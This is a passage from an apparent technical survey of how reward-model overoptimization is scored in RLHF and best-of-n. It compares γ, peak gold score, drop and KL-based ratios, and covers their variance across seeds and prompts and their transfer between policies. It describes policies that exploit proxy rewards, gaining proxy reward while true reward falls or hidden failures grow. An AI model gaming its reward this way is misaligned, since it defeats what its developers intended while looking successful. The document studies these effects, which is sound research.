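| γ, proxy against gold, k = 2 | lower | 0.89 | 0.75 | B |
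| γ, proxy against gold, k = 3 | lower | 1.22 | 1.25 | A |
| Area under the gold curve, k = 2 | higher | 0.88 | 1.07 | B |
| Area under the gold curve, k = 3 | higher | 1.62 | 1.80 | B |

The table includes the area under the gold curve because this area determines how the selection version of γ ranks the reward models. In that version, both curves show gold reward.

### Why the orders differ

At distance d, Model B's lead in gold reward is d(0.20 − 0.08d), where 0.20 is the difference in α and 0.08 is the difference in β. The difference in α therefore matters most at first, and the difference in β matters more as optimization continues. Model B's lead grows until d = 1.25 (n ≈ 12), then shrinks until Model A overtakes it at d = 2.5 (n ≈ 1,400). The areas under the two gold curves are not equal until d = 3.75 (n ≈ 3.5 million).

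For any two gold curves of this form that cross, these three distances are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. The gold areas therefore change order later than the curves themselves. Best-of-n will rarely sample the 3.5 million answers needed for the areas to change order, so in practice Model B would almost always have the larger gold area, even in experiments that end well after Model A has overtaken it. The version of γ that compares proxy with gold changes order sooner, at k = 2.9, because it also depends on the two proxy curves.

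The peak gold score and the drop can rank reward models differently, because the peak gold score doesn't include the fall after the peak and the drop doesn't include the peak's height. The weak reward model with α = 0.08 and β = 0.02 has a peak gold score a tenth of Model B's, but its drop at k = 3 is only 0.02, which is smaller than Model A's. Its β is also the lowest of the three.

If one reward model has both the higher α and the lower β, every score in the table except the proxy version of γ ranks the two models the same way, apart from ties in the drop. Some scores must disagree when the model with the higher α also has the higher β, as it does here. How often the scores conflict in practice therefore depends on how α and β vary together across real reward models.

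### Five measures of decline in simulated environments

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared five scores on the same curves. The curves came from small simulated decision problems instead of language models. Each problem has a finite number of states and actions, and a reward for reaching each state. For example, an agent might move around a grid or have to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. Other problems have random or cyclic connections between states.

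For each problem, the team drew a true reward function and a second, unrelated one at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make the proxies. Optimization pressure is e^(−s), where s is the strength of a term that keeps the policy random. At a pressure near 0, the policy acts almost at random, and at 1, it is the best possible policy for the proxy. The team rescaled the true reward so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1.

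Their five measures all describe a curve of true reward against pressure that rises to a peak and then falls:

- *Normalized drop height* is the difference between the peak and the true reward at full pressure. It is the drop, measured at the very end of optimization.
- *Simple integration* is the area under the curve before the peak multiplied by the area under it after the peak.
- *Weighted correlation–anticorrelation* multiplies the strength of the positive correlation between pressure and true reward before the peak by the strength of the negative correlation after it. A further factor, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pressure at the peak, gives most weight to peaks in the middle of the range.
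- *Regression angle* fits a straight line on each side of the peak and multiplies the angle of the rise by the angle of the fall.
- *Relative weighted integration* uses a second curve, the true reward of a policy trained directly on the true reward. It multiplies the area between the two curves before the peak by the area between them after it. The printed formula also has weights for the peak's position, but they cancel.

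Relative weighted integration is the closest of the five to γ. It resembles the selection version because both of its curves show true reward.

The formulas may not rank reward models the same way. A correlation measures how steady a fall is, not how large, so a tiny but perfectly steady fall counts as much as a collapse. Simple integration, taken literally, can even give a lower score when the drop is larger. Suppose the true reward rises steadily to 1 at a pressure of 0.5, then falls at once to 0.9 and stays there. The product of the areas is 0.11. If the reward falls to 0.1 instead, the drop is nine times as large, but the product is only 0.01.

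Karwowski and colleagues nevertheless found that all five measures were highly correlated. They concluded that it makes sense to speak of a quantitative score for this effect, and used the normalized drop height in the rest of their work because it is the simplest. Their appendix describes a data set of 40,000 environments, but its counts for each type add up to 4,000. The larger figure may count ten proxies for each environment, as in their main experiment.

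### What the agreement covers

The team designed all five measures to detect a sudden drop in true reward as pressure increases. None of them measures how much a policy improves before the drop, which is the purpose of the peak gold score and α. The agreement among the five measures therefore supports using the drop in place of a more complicated measure of decline. It does not resolve the conflict, illustrated by Models A and B, between the peak gold score and the drop.

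The correlations also leave out some of the hardest cases. Karwowski and colleagues calculated them only for curves whose drop occurs at a pressure above 0.3, "to avoid selecting adversarial examples", presumably meaning proxies so opposed to the true reward that almost any optimization does harm. If a curve falls from the start, the normalized drop height can be large, but simple integration, the correlation measure and relative weighted integration are all zero, because each includes a factor that is zero when the peak is at zero pressure. So excluding early drops removes the curves on which the measures would disagree most. Gui and colleagues found such curves with language models on a coding benchmark.

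The result may also not hold for language models for other reasons. In a small environment, researchers can calculate the policy at every level of optimization pressure almost exactly and follow the curve to its true end. Language model experiments have sampling noise and stop at a limit the researchers choose, and the drop depends strongly on that limit. Researchers also don't know the best and worst possible policies for a language model, which set the scale of the true reward.

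The curves may also have different shapes. In these environments, a policy's average true reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Optimization moves in a straight line until it reaches a face, then changes direction along it. The true reward can start to fall at such a turn, so many of the falls are abrupt. Measures that agree on abrupt falls might disagree on the broad, flat peaks of best-of-n curves.

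Even in the simulations, the drop often could not rank the proxies. In the main experiment, which had 30,400 combinations of environment, proxy and settings, the true reward fell after a peak in only 19.3% of cases. In the rest, the drop was zero regardless of how much the policy improved.

The size of the drop also only partly predicted the value of stopping early. Karwowski and colleagues tested a cautious rule that treats any reward within a given angle of the proxy as a plausible true reward, and stops once further optimization could reduce one of them. Where there was a drop, its size explained only 23% of the variance in how much true reward the rule lost. On the fitted line, the rule does better than full optimization only if the drop exceeds about 0.21, roughly a fifth of the distance between the worst and best policies.

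### Three summaries of best-of-32 curves

Frick and colleagues scored 14 reward models on three numbers from each best-of-n curve: its maximum, its end score at n = 32, and a squared error. Four language models wrote 32 answers to each prompt, on five benchmarks with checkable answers covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, coding and following instructions.

The squared error compares the correctness of the selected answer with that of the best answer in the group, averaged over n from 1 to 32. Because an answer is either right or wrong, the error is 1 if the reward model picks a wrong answer when a correct one was available, and 0 otherwise. The average is thus the mean distance between a perfect selector's accuracy curve and the reward model's. The perfect selector's curve is the same for every reward model, so the squared error ranks reward models by their mean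 accuracy, much like the selection version of γ.

However, the two scores weight the curve differently. The squared error weights every n equally, so the values from 17 to 32 get half the weight. These values cover only about 13% of the range on the d axis, which γ uses. The squared error is therefore closer to an end score than γ is.

Averaged over the four answer-writing models, the maximum and the end score ranked the 14 reward models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This is expected at n = 32, because gold curves like those of Models A and B are still rising there, so their maximum is the end score.

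The agreement was weaker where the curves fell further. The average drop was 3.3 percentage points on answers by Gemma 2, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and 6.1 points on answers by Claude 3 Haiku, with a correlation of 0.81. On the Claude 3 Haiku answers, for example, InternLM2-7B-Reward tied for fourth by its maximum but came tenth by its end score.

*RHyVE* (2026) studies reward functions written by language models for simulated control tasks. It reports both peak and late performance because a method can succeed briefly and then collapse. It also recalculates the end scores from the full learning curves because different logging systems had produced inconsistent summary values.

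#### Do the summaries predict human preferences?

Frick and colleagues then trained a policy with each of nine reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the team used the answer the reward model scored highest as the preferred answer and one from a random rank as the rejected answer. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for blind comparisons, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and three models without this training.

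The published scores give these correlations with the policies' Arena ratings:

| Score | All nine reward models | Without Athene-RM-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| End score | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| Squared error | −0.49 | −0.05 |
| Ranking accuracy on human votes | 0.71 | 0.55 |

A useful squared error should have a negative correlation, since a smaller error is better. The correlations for all three summaries of the curve have the expected sign, but almost entirely because of Athene-RM-70B, which scores far better than the other reward models on each summary and also produced the best-rated policy. Among the other eight reward models, the summaries have almost no predictive value. Ranking accuracy, measured on a separate set of human comparisons, is a better predictor in both columns.

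With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.53 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.9. The correlations of 0.53, 0.45 and −0.49 are therefore far too close in magnitude for the experiment to show which summary of the curve is best.

This is also not a fair test of the summaries' main purpose. Frick and colleagues note that the maximum, end score and squared error may matter little for DPO, which here learned from a fixed set of answers, and may be more useful for methods more prone to overoptimization. Ranking accuracy also had an advantage because it was based on human votes, as the Arena ratings were, while the curves measured correctness.

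### Another "degree of overoptimization"

Kim and colleagues call γ the degree of overoptimization, but *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) had already used that name for a different quantity, the policy's mean gold reward divided by its mean proxy reward. This ratio is 1 when there is no overoptimization, and lower values are worse, whereas γ is 0 at best and higher values are worse. If both curves are straight lines from the origin, the proxy version of γ is 1/ratio − 1, so a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a γ of 1.

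For a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the ratio is the constant fraction given earlier:

ratio = σ²/(σ² + τ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the gold reward and τ² is the variance of the noise. Because the fraction is the same at every distance, the formula cannot produce a peak.

In the same model, ranking accuracy alone determines the ratio. Wen and colleagues calculate the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple exact form:

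ratio = cos²(π(1 − accuracy))

An accuracy of 75% gives a ratio of 0.50, and an accuracy of 80% gives 0.65.

Once the gold curve bends, the ratio depends on where it is measured. At d = 1 it is 0.56 for Model A and 0.63 for Model B, so B ranks higher. At d = 3 it is 0.32 for A and 0.24 for B, so A ranks higher. The ranking changes at d = 1.9 (n of about 110), well before the ranking by γ does, because γ includes the whole curve up to the point of measurement and the ratio uses only that point.

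The ratio also depends on how the reward scores are scaled. The team normalized the scores before estimating the ratio for best-of-n. If they did this by dividing each model's scores by their own standard deviation, the noise model predicts a ratio equal to the square root of the formula's value. Equal amounts of signal and noise would then give 0.71 instead of 0.50.

#### Similar accuracy, different curves

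To test the relationship, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs.

Under best-of-n, some of the estimated ratios were far from the value that accuracy predicted. The gold curves hardly fell when the gold standard was the reward model trained without flipped labels, but nearly all of them fell noticeably when it was the one trained with 15% of its labels flipped, even for pairs with similar accuracy.

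The team also used the normalized drop ratio, which is the gold reward gained by optimizing against the proxy divided by the gold reward gained by optimizing against the gold standard in the same way. Despite its name, it does not measure a drop from a peak. The ratio's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

When the two reward models in a pair swap roles, accuracy stays about the same because it only measures how often they agree. The normalized drop ratio showed no such symmetry, so two optimization results with the same accuracy can differ just because the models swapped roles. PPO produced more extreme ratios than best-of-n.

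### Gaps without losses, and losses without a drop

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses terms from economics to distinguish several of these quantities. The difference between proxy and gold reward is "rent", the share of reward that the gold standard does not support is "capture", and the fall in gold reward is "deadweight loss". If capture is a share of the proxy reward, it equals one minus Wen and colleagues' ratio.

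Like γ, rent can be large without any deadweight loss. The paper's best-of-n experiments use 256 answers per prompt, a distance of at most about 4.5 nats. At that distance, the gap between proxy and gold reward would be 0.96 for Model A and 1.11 for Model B, but Model A's gold curve would still be rising and Model B's would have fallen by less than 0.01. Both models would therefore seem to have a substantial problem if scored by the gap, and almost none if scored by the drop.

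A policy can also get worse in an important way without any fall in the gold reward. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained on rewards from vision models, describes cases where the task success rate rises while one kind of failure becomes more common. The simulator records both outcomes independently of the reward. If task success is the gold standard, the drop is zero and the peak is at the end of the range, so neither score reflects the growing failure. Detecting it requires a separate curve for that failure.

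## How much do the scores change with the seed and the sample?

Model B's peak gold score is 0.80 and Model A's is 0.75. That difference would mean little if training Model A again with a new seed could move its peak by 0.10. How much a score varies depends on which part of the experiment you repeat.

### Sources of variation

| What varies | How to measure the variation |
|---|---|
| Reward model | Train it again with a new seed |
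| Policy training | Run PPO again against the same reward model |
| Prompts | Evaluate on other prompts, or resample the existing ones |
| Sampled answers | Draw new answers to the same prompts |
| Gold labels | Draw noisy labels again and retrain the reward model on them |

A best-of-n experiment with one reward model and one pool of answers can measure only the variation from prompts and sampled answers. Resampling the pool, however many times, can't show which answers a retrained reward model would pick.

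The same limit applies to repeated tests of a trained policy. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.056 for repeated benchmark evaluations of fixed checkpoints, but notes that these do not estimate the variation between training seeds.

That variation can be much larger, as *Why2Speak* (2026) found in a study of reasoning, not overoptimization. It trained policies with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each, and measured how strongly their behavior depended on their reasoning. With one objective, the three seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, even though the second had the opposite sign. The variation between runs exceeded the difference between the two objectives.

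None of the following experiments measures how much a new draw of gold labels would change the curve. Gao and colleagues tried drawing labels at random but got noisier results, so they always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels but trained every seed on identical data, so all their reward models learned from the same wrong labels. Aouad and colleagues also drew their noisy labels only once.

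### Estimating a best-of-n curve from one pool

The method introduced earlier, which computes a whole best-of-n curve from one pool of N answers, comes from Nakano, Hilton and colleagues' *WebGPT* (2021). Both Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues adopted it. The estimate for one prompt is

R(n) = Σ gᵢ · C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

The sum runs from i = n to N, and gᵢ is the gold score of the answer with the i-th lowest proxy reward.

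For example, suppose the pool has four answers:

| Position by proxy reward | Gold score | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimate** | | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Of the six possible pairs, the answer in position 4 wins all three that include it, the answer in position 3 wins two, and the answer in position 2 wins one. These counts give the weights for n = 2.

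The estimator is unbiased because each group of n answers from the pool is a random sample of n answers. Over many pools, the estimate averages to the true value for this prompt and reward model.

A single pool can still be misleading, because one answer can change the shape of the curve. If the answer in position 4 had a gold score of 0.9 instead of 0.3, the estimates would be 0.60, 0.83, 0.90 and 0.90, so the curve would no longer fall after n = 2.

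#### Few answers near the full pool size

As n approaches N, the estimate depends on fewer answers. The estimate is a weighted average, and it is about as noisy as a plain average of m answers, where m is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For large n, m is roughly 2N/n − 1. In Aouad and colleagues' pools of N = 8,192 answers, m is about 15 answers per prompt at n = 1,000 and three at n = 4,096.

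More answers per prompt help only up to a point, because the prompts are also a sample. With P prompts, the variance of the mean gold gain is roughly

(B + W/m) / P

where B is the variance of the true gain between prompts and W is the variance of gold reward among the answers selected for one prompt. Suppose B is 0.25, W is 0.75 and P is 128. The standard error is then 0.088 at the full pool size, where m is 1, and 0.048 when m is 15. Even an unlimited pool would only reduce it to 0.044. Beyond that, the experiment needs more prompts.

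#### Why the points move together

All the points on a best-of-n curve come from the same pool of answers. When n and n′ are well below the pool size, the errors from sampling answers at n and n′ have a correlation of about 2√(nn′)/(n + n′). This is 0.94 between n and 2n, and 0.57 between n and 10n. An unusual set of prompts also shifts many points in the same direction.

A best-of-n curve looks smooth even when it is imprecise, and a fit that treats its points as independent gives error bars that are too small. A better method is to resample whole prompts and recompute the curve and its score each time.

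The noise is easier to see when each point comes from a separate training run. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) trained policies with different strengths of KL penalty and plotted each one's final reward against its KL distance. The reward did not rise steadily with KL, which the paper attributes to substantial noise in training.

### Why the highest point is too high

The observed peak gold score is biased upward. The estimate at the true best n is correct on average, but the observed peak is always at least as high as that estimate, and is higher whenever another point on the curve happens to exceed it.

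Suppose the curve is flat near its peak, with a true gain of 0.50 at five tested values of n. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of the five estimates is 0.558 on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.518 on average. Correlation between points on a best-of-n curve therefore reduces the upward bias in the estimated peak.

Choosing n on half of the prompts and scoring on the other half removes this bias. The second half's errors did not affect the choice, so they average to zero, and the expected score in the example is exactly 0.50. On a curve that is not flat, the chosen n will sometimes miss the true peak, so the result slightly underestimates the peak on average. It is still an unbiased estimate of the score that this method of choosing n achieves. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data.

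The split has to be between prompts, because splitting each prompt's answers into two pools removes the effect of chance in the sampled answers but not in the choice of prompts. Neither kind of split helps if a team trains several reward models and reports only the one with the highest peak.

Choosing the best checkpoint of a training run causes the same bias. Raychev and colleagues evaluated their policies every 10 steps, usually 47 times per run, and reported both the highest rating and the average of the top five. The average is steadier but still biased. If the true curve were flat and the errors independent, the highest of 47 ratings would be about 2.2 standard deviations too high, and the average of the top five about 1.7.

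### How errors in α and β affect the scores

A fitted score inherits the errors in α and β. Under the best-of-n formula, the peak KL is α²/(4β²) and the peak height is α²/(4β). If α has a small relative error a, β has a relative error b, and the two errors have correlation ρ, then the relative errors are

peak KL: 2√(a² + b² − 2ρab)

peak height: √(4a² + b² − 4ρab)

With errors of 5% in α and 10% in β and a correlation of 0.9, the peak KL is uncertain by about 12% and the peak height by 4.5%. Without the correlation, the figures are 22% and 14%. The same method gives the uncertainty of Model B's other scores at a range limit of k = 3, treating its proxy curve as known exactly:

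| Score | Value | Uncertainty, ρ = 0.9 | Uncertainty, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak KL | 4 nats | 12% | 22% |
| Peak gold score | 0.80 | 4.5% | 14% |
| End score | 0.60 | 15% | 36% |
| Drop | 0.20 | 33% | 54% |
| Area under the gold curve | 1.80 | 4.5% | 14% |
| γ, proxy against gold | 1.25 | 8% | 25% |

The drop is the least certain score because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. The area is among the most certain because it averages over the whole curve.

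The errors in α and β are correlated because they partly cancel over the measured range, as in the fit to Model B up to n = 32. For a least-squares fit to points spread evenly from d = 0 to any limit, with independent errors of equal size, the correlation is √15/4, or about 0.97. To calculate the uncertainty of the peak, readers need this correlation as well as the error bars for α and β.

If Models A and B both have the errors assumed above, with ρ = 0.9 and independent experiments, the difference of 0.05 between their peak gold scores has a standard error of 0.049, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference of 2.25 nats in peak KL has a standard error of 0.88. This difference is clearer, even though peak KL is the less precise score, because the two models differ more in where they peak than in how high.

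Under the PPO formula, the relative error in the peak KL is α/β times as large, so with α/β = 2 and ρ = 0.9 it is 24% instead of 12%. The uncertainty of the peak height remains 4.5%.

All of this concerns errors in fitting one curve. When a team retrains the reward model, the true α and β change too, and these changes need not be positively correlated. A luckier training run might have both a higher α and a lower β. If α still varied by 5% and β by 10%, but with a correlation of −0.5, the peak KL would vary by 26% and the peak height by 17%. Applying the correlation from a single fit to differences between seeds could therefore make the scores look far more reproducible than they are.

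### What happens when reward models are retrained

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied reward models that differed only in their seeds. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed controlled the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They aimed to combine the models into ensembles, but the comparisons between single models show how much a seed matters.

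The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, but they behaved differently under optimization. When two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they did not. Random picks would agree 1.6% of the time.

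The models also gave the selected summaries different scores. Best-of-64 improved the mean reward by 2.21 when scored by the model that selected the summaries. The improvement was 1.96 (89% as much) when scored by models with the same pretraining seed as the selecting model, and 1.68 (76%) when scored by models with a different one.

The 76% figure is nearly the same at every n from 2 to 64. Independent noise would produce the same pattern, lowering the slope without adding a bend. Up to n = 64 (3.2 nats), the disagreement between seeds therefore seems more likely to affect α than β. The disagreement also did not shrink with model size, since the corresponding figure for the smallest models was 80%.

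These figures compare reward models with one another, not with a gold standard. Eisenstein and colleagues also scored the selected answers with a larger T5 model, but they report only the average for single reward models, not the spread. Two reward models can pick different answers that are equally good, so the gold scores may vary much less than the picks.

Seeds can also affect what a policy learns to exploit. In one experiment, the team trained chat policies with PPO against five reward models with different pretraining seeds. With three of the five, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data.

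Coste and colleagues trained five reward models from the same pretrained model, changing only the order of the training data and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the reward. If Eisenstein and colleagues' results carry over, these five models vary less than independently pretrained ones would. Coste and colleagues plot the mean best-of-n gold curve with its standard deviation, and each seed's own curve.

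They give numerical spreads only for the final policies, where they compare an ensemble's policy with the policy from each of the five single reward models. The ensemble's win rate had a standard deviation across the five comparisons of about 1 percentage point for best-of-n and 3 to 4 points for PPO.

#### Averaging curves or averaging scores

Averaging the curves across seeds and then finding the peak gives a different result from averaging each seed's peak. If Models A and B were two seeds of the same reward model, their average gold curve would peak at 0.766, at 4.8 nats, while their separate peaks would average 0.775, at an average of 5.1 nats. The difference is small here but grows when seeds peak at very different distances, as in Khalaf and colleagues' experiment, where some curves fell from the start and others rose late. Calculating the score for each seed before averaging avoids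 this problem and also gives the spread across seeds.

Gao and colleagues averaged over seeds for most of the points in one plot, which shows validation loss against the gold score at n = 1,000. Their plots of α and β against the amount of data average over reward model sizes instead. They don't report how much α, β or the peak vary between seeds.

Their results provide some indirect evidence. α and β changed smoothly as the reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so the variation between seeds must have been small compared with the effect of a thousandfold change in size. It could still be large compared with the difference between two similar reward models.

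Aouad and colleagues don't describe repeating their experiments with different seeds. They compare scaling laws using paired tests with p-values as low as 10⁻³⁰. Ten reward models are too few to give p-values that low, so the tests presumably pair the 128 evaluation prompts. Such tests show that the result would probably hold for other prompts, but not whether it would hold if the reward models were retrained.

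### What happens when policy training is repeated

Coste and colleagues ran their main PPO experiments with three policy seeds. The results varied little enough between seeds that they used a single policy seed for the other PPO plots, while still averaging over the five reward models. The reward model's seed therefore seems to matter more than the policy's in their setup.

Three runs are too few to estimate reliably how much scores vary between runs. If the scores are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to about six times the value observed in three runs. With five runs, the interval is 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value.

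Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the whole curve of gold reward against KL distance with three seeds. Their method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. Because different runs reach different KL distances at the same training step, they interpolated each curve to a common set of KL values, then calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping (resampling the results with replacement).

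This is a sensible way to combine PPO curves, but three runs limit how informative the intervals can be. A bootstrap average of three runs always falls within their range, and if the runs are independent, that range contains the median of all possible runs only 75% of the time.

PPO also adds uncertainty to the horizontal axis. The direct estimate of KL distance, the average log-probability ratio over sampled answers, is noisy and can be negative. Coste and colleagues therefore used half the average squared log ratio, which cannot be negative but is biased. If the log ratio of whole answers is normally distributed and the true KL distance is K, this estimate averages K + K²/2, so a distance of 2 nats would appear as 4. Applying the formula token by token would make the bias much smaller. Two teams that estimate KL differently could thus report different peak KLs for identical policies.

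Raychev and colleagues calculated intervals by resampling the matches behind their ratings. These intervals cover noise in the comparisons between the trained policies, but not the effect of training the policies again. Their main result held in seven of eight matched settings, which makes it somewhat stronger than a result from a single run. If the settings were independent, chance alone would produce at least seven out of eight in the same direction about 4% of the time, but the settings share a model family, training data and a gold standard.

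### Which scores have a published seed spread

The studies that repeated training give these spreads:

| Score | Across reward model seeds | Across policy seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | Eisenstein and colleagues: 0.3 to 1.2 points | does not apply |
| Gold reward at each KL distance | Coste and colleagues: five seeds, plotted | Coste and colleagues, Ackermann and colleagues: three seeds each, plotted |
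| Win rate against the final policy | Coste and colleagues: about 1 point (best-of-n), 3 to 4 points (PPO) | no separate figure |
| Peak gold score, peak KL, drop | no figures, but Coste and colleagues plot the separate curves | no figures |
| α and β | no figures | no figures |
| γ | no figures | does not apply to best-of-n |

Readers could estimate the peak gold score, peak KL and drop for each seed from Coste and colleagues' separate curves, but these cover only five seeds of one small reward model. Kim and colleagues measured γ on only one copy of each of 14 existing reward models, so readers cannot estimate from their values how much γ would change if a developer trained the same reward model again.

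## Do the scores carry over to another policy, optimizer or gold standard?

Developers often test a reward model on a small policy and then use it to train a larger one. Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward models. The larger policy gained less gold reward, but the two gold curves peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster and peak earlier. They suggest that RLHF may work like Bayesian updating with the initial policy as the prior. A larger policy would then start from a better model of human answers but would not optimize any harder.

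If this pattern holds exactly, only some scores carry over. Under the best-of-n formula, lowering the peak without moving it means lowering α and β by the same percentage. The peak KL stays the same, while the peak gold score and the drop shrink. The proxy version of γ rises because the same gap is divided by a smaller gold area. If Model A's gold gains were a quarter lower with an unchanged gap, its γ at k = 2 would rise from 0.89 to 1.19, even though the policy would be exploiting the reward model no more than before.

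This comparison covers only two sizes of one model family, both fine-tuned on the same kind of human demonstrations. It doesn't show what happens with a policy from another family.

### The same reward models on two unrelated policies

Kim and colleagues ran a broader test, measuring γ for 14 reward models on the math-specialized policy MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Lower γ is better. The last column, discussed below, uses a gold reward model instead of correctness.

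| Reward model | Mistral policy, correctness | Llama policy, correctness | Mistral policy, gold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1 PRM 7B | 0.416 | 0.435 | 0 (is the gold model) |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM 7B | 0.457 | 0.349 | 0.307 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.598 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.661 | 0.598 | 0.548 |
| GRM Llama3 8B | 0.736 | 0.772 | 0.667 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 0.752 | 0.736 | 0.663 |
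| Math-Shepherd PRM 7B | 0.757 | 0.623 | 0.634 |
| ReasonEval 7B | 0.772 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.720 |
| Eurus 7B | 0.801 | 0.743 | 0.777 |
| Llemma PRM 7B | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.815 |
| GRM Gemma 2B | 0.924 | 0.852 | 0.886 |
| Beaver 7B | 0.970 | 0.949 | 0.971 |
| OASST Pythia 1.4B | 0.994 | 1.018 | 0.994 |

The values for the two policies agree well, with a correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.93. They differ by 0.05 on average, and 82 of the 91 pairs of reward models have the same order on both policies.

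Most of this agreement comes from the clearly good and clearly bad reward models. Six of the 14 have values between 0.736 and 0.801 on the Mistral policy, and the rank correlation among these six is only 0.14. The best reward model also changes, from Skywork-o1 on the Mistral policy to Qwen2.5-Math on the Llama policy. γ can therefore separate strong from weak reward models on a new policy, but it can't separate those with similar values.

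γ measured on one policy also predicts how well PPO works on the other. The Mistral values explain 82% of the variance in the Llama policy's accuracy after PPO, across nine reward models. The Llama policy's own values explain the same share. In the other direction, the Llama values explain 85% of the variance across ten reward models, compared with 75% for the Mistral policy's own values. Ten reward models are too few to make much of that difference, but there is no sign here that developers must measure γ on the policy they intend to train.

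The two policies are similar in size, however, and both answered the same 500 mathematics problems, which makes agreement more likely.

### Why one reward model can suit one policy and not another

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from differences in reward among the answers it produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning is slow when the variance of these rewards, called the reward variance, is low, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks answers.

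The reason is easiest to see in a policy that has a separate adjustable number for each answer. At the start of training, the gradient for an answer is

p(r − r̄)

where p is the answer's probability, r is its proxy reward and r̄ is the policy's mean proxy reward. If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, r − r̄ is small for each of them. An unlikely answer with an outstanding reward contributes little because p is small. In the general result, the time needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold.

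The same reward model can therefore work well for training one policy and badly for another. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers. One reward model gives a high reward only to the first, and another only to the second. A policy that produces the first answer 10% of the time and the second one time in a million learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. A policy with these probabilities reversed learns better from the second reward model. Razin and colleagues use this construction in their proof, with policies that start from the same mean gold reward.

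They also tested the idea with four public reward models and initial policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. They trained each policy with RLOO, a method related to PPO that uses less compute, and repeated each run three times. Different reward models produced the highest gold reward for different policies. One reward model had the highest variance on every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the highest gold reward.

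Best-of-n does not depend on reward variance, because it uses only the order of the answers. In another experiment, the team compressed the gold model's reward differences while preserving its ranking of the answers. The compressed model and the gold model would have identical gold curves under best-of-n, so any score based on those curves would be the same for both. In reinforcement learning, however, the compressed model raised a 2.8-billion-parameter policy's gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across this model and five trained proxies, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gold reward gained in the first epoch. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28, though the compressed model is part of the reason it is negative.

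These results mostly concern how fast the policy learns over a few epochs, not how high the gold reward eventually peaks. When the policy was trained on a proxy, the gold reward leveled off sooner than when the policy was trained on the gold model, and it could fall if training continued. The more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance, so the ranking of the same runs can depend on whether they are plotted against training steps or KL.

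*RewardBench 2* (2025) asks reward models to pick the one correct answer out of four. The scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 performance, but scores predicted PPO results less well. The team trained the same initial policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Those built from the policy's own model line, with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5, all produced similarly good policies. Reward models built from a different starting model often failed to improve the policy, even with top benchmark scores.

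The team reported the best checkpoint of each PPO run, so stopping too late does not explain the failures. Best-of-n sampling from the same policy did not reveal the problem. A developer who relies on a score from a best-of-n curve could therefore miss it, even after measuring the curve on the right policy.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n, as measured by KL distance, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy because its KL distance grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO changes the policy a little at each step, starting from the result of the previous step. Without a KL penalty, its KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

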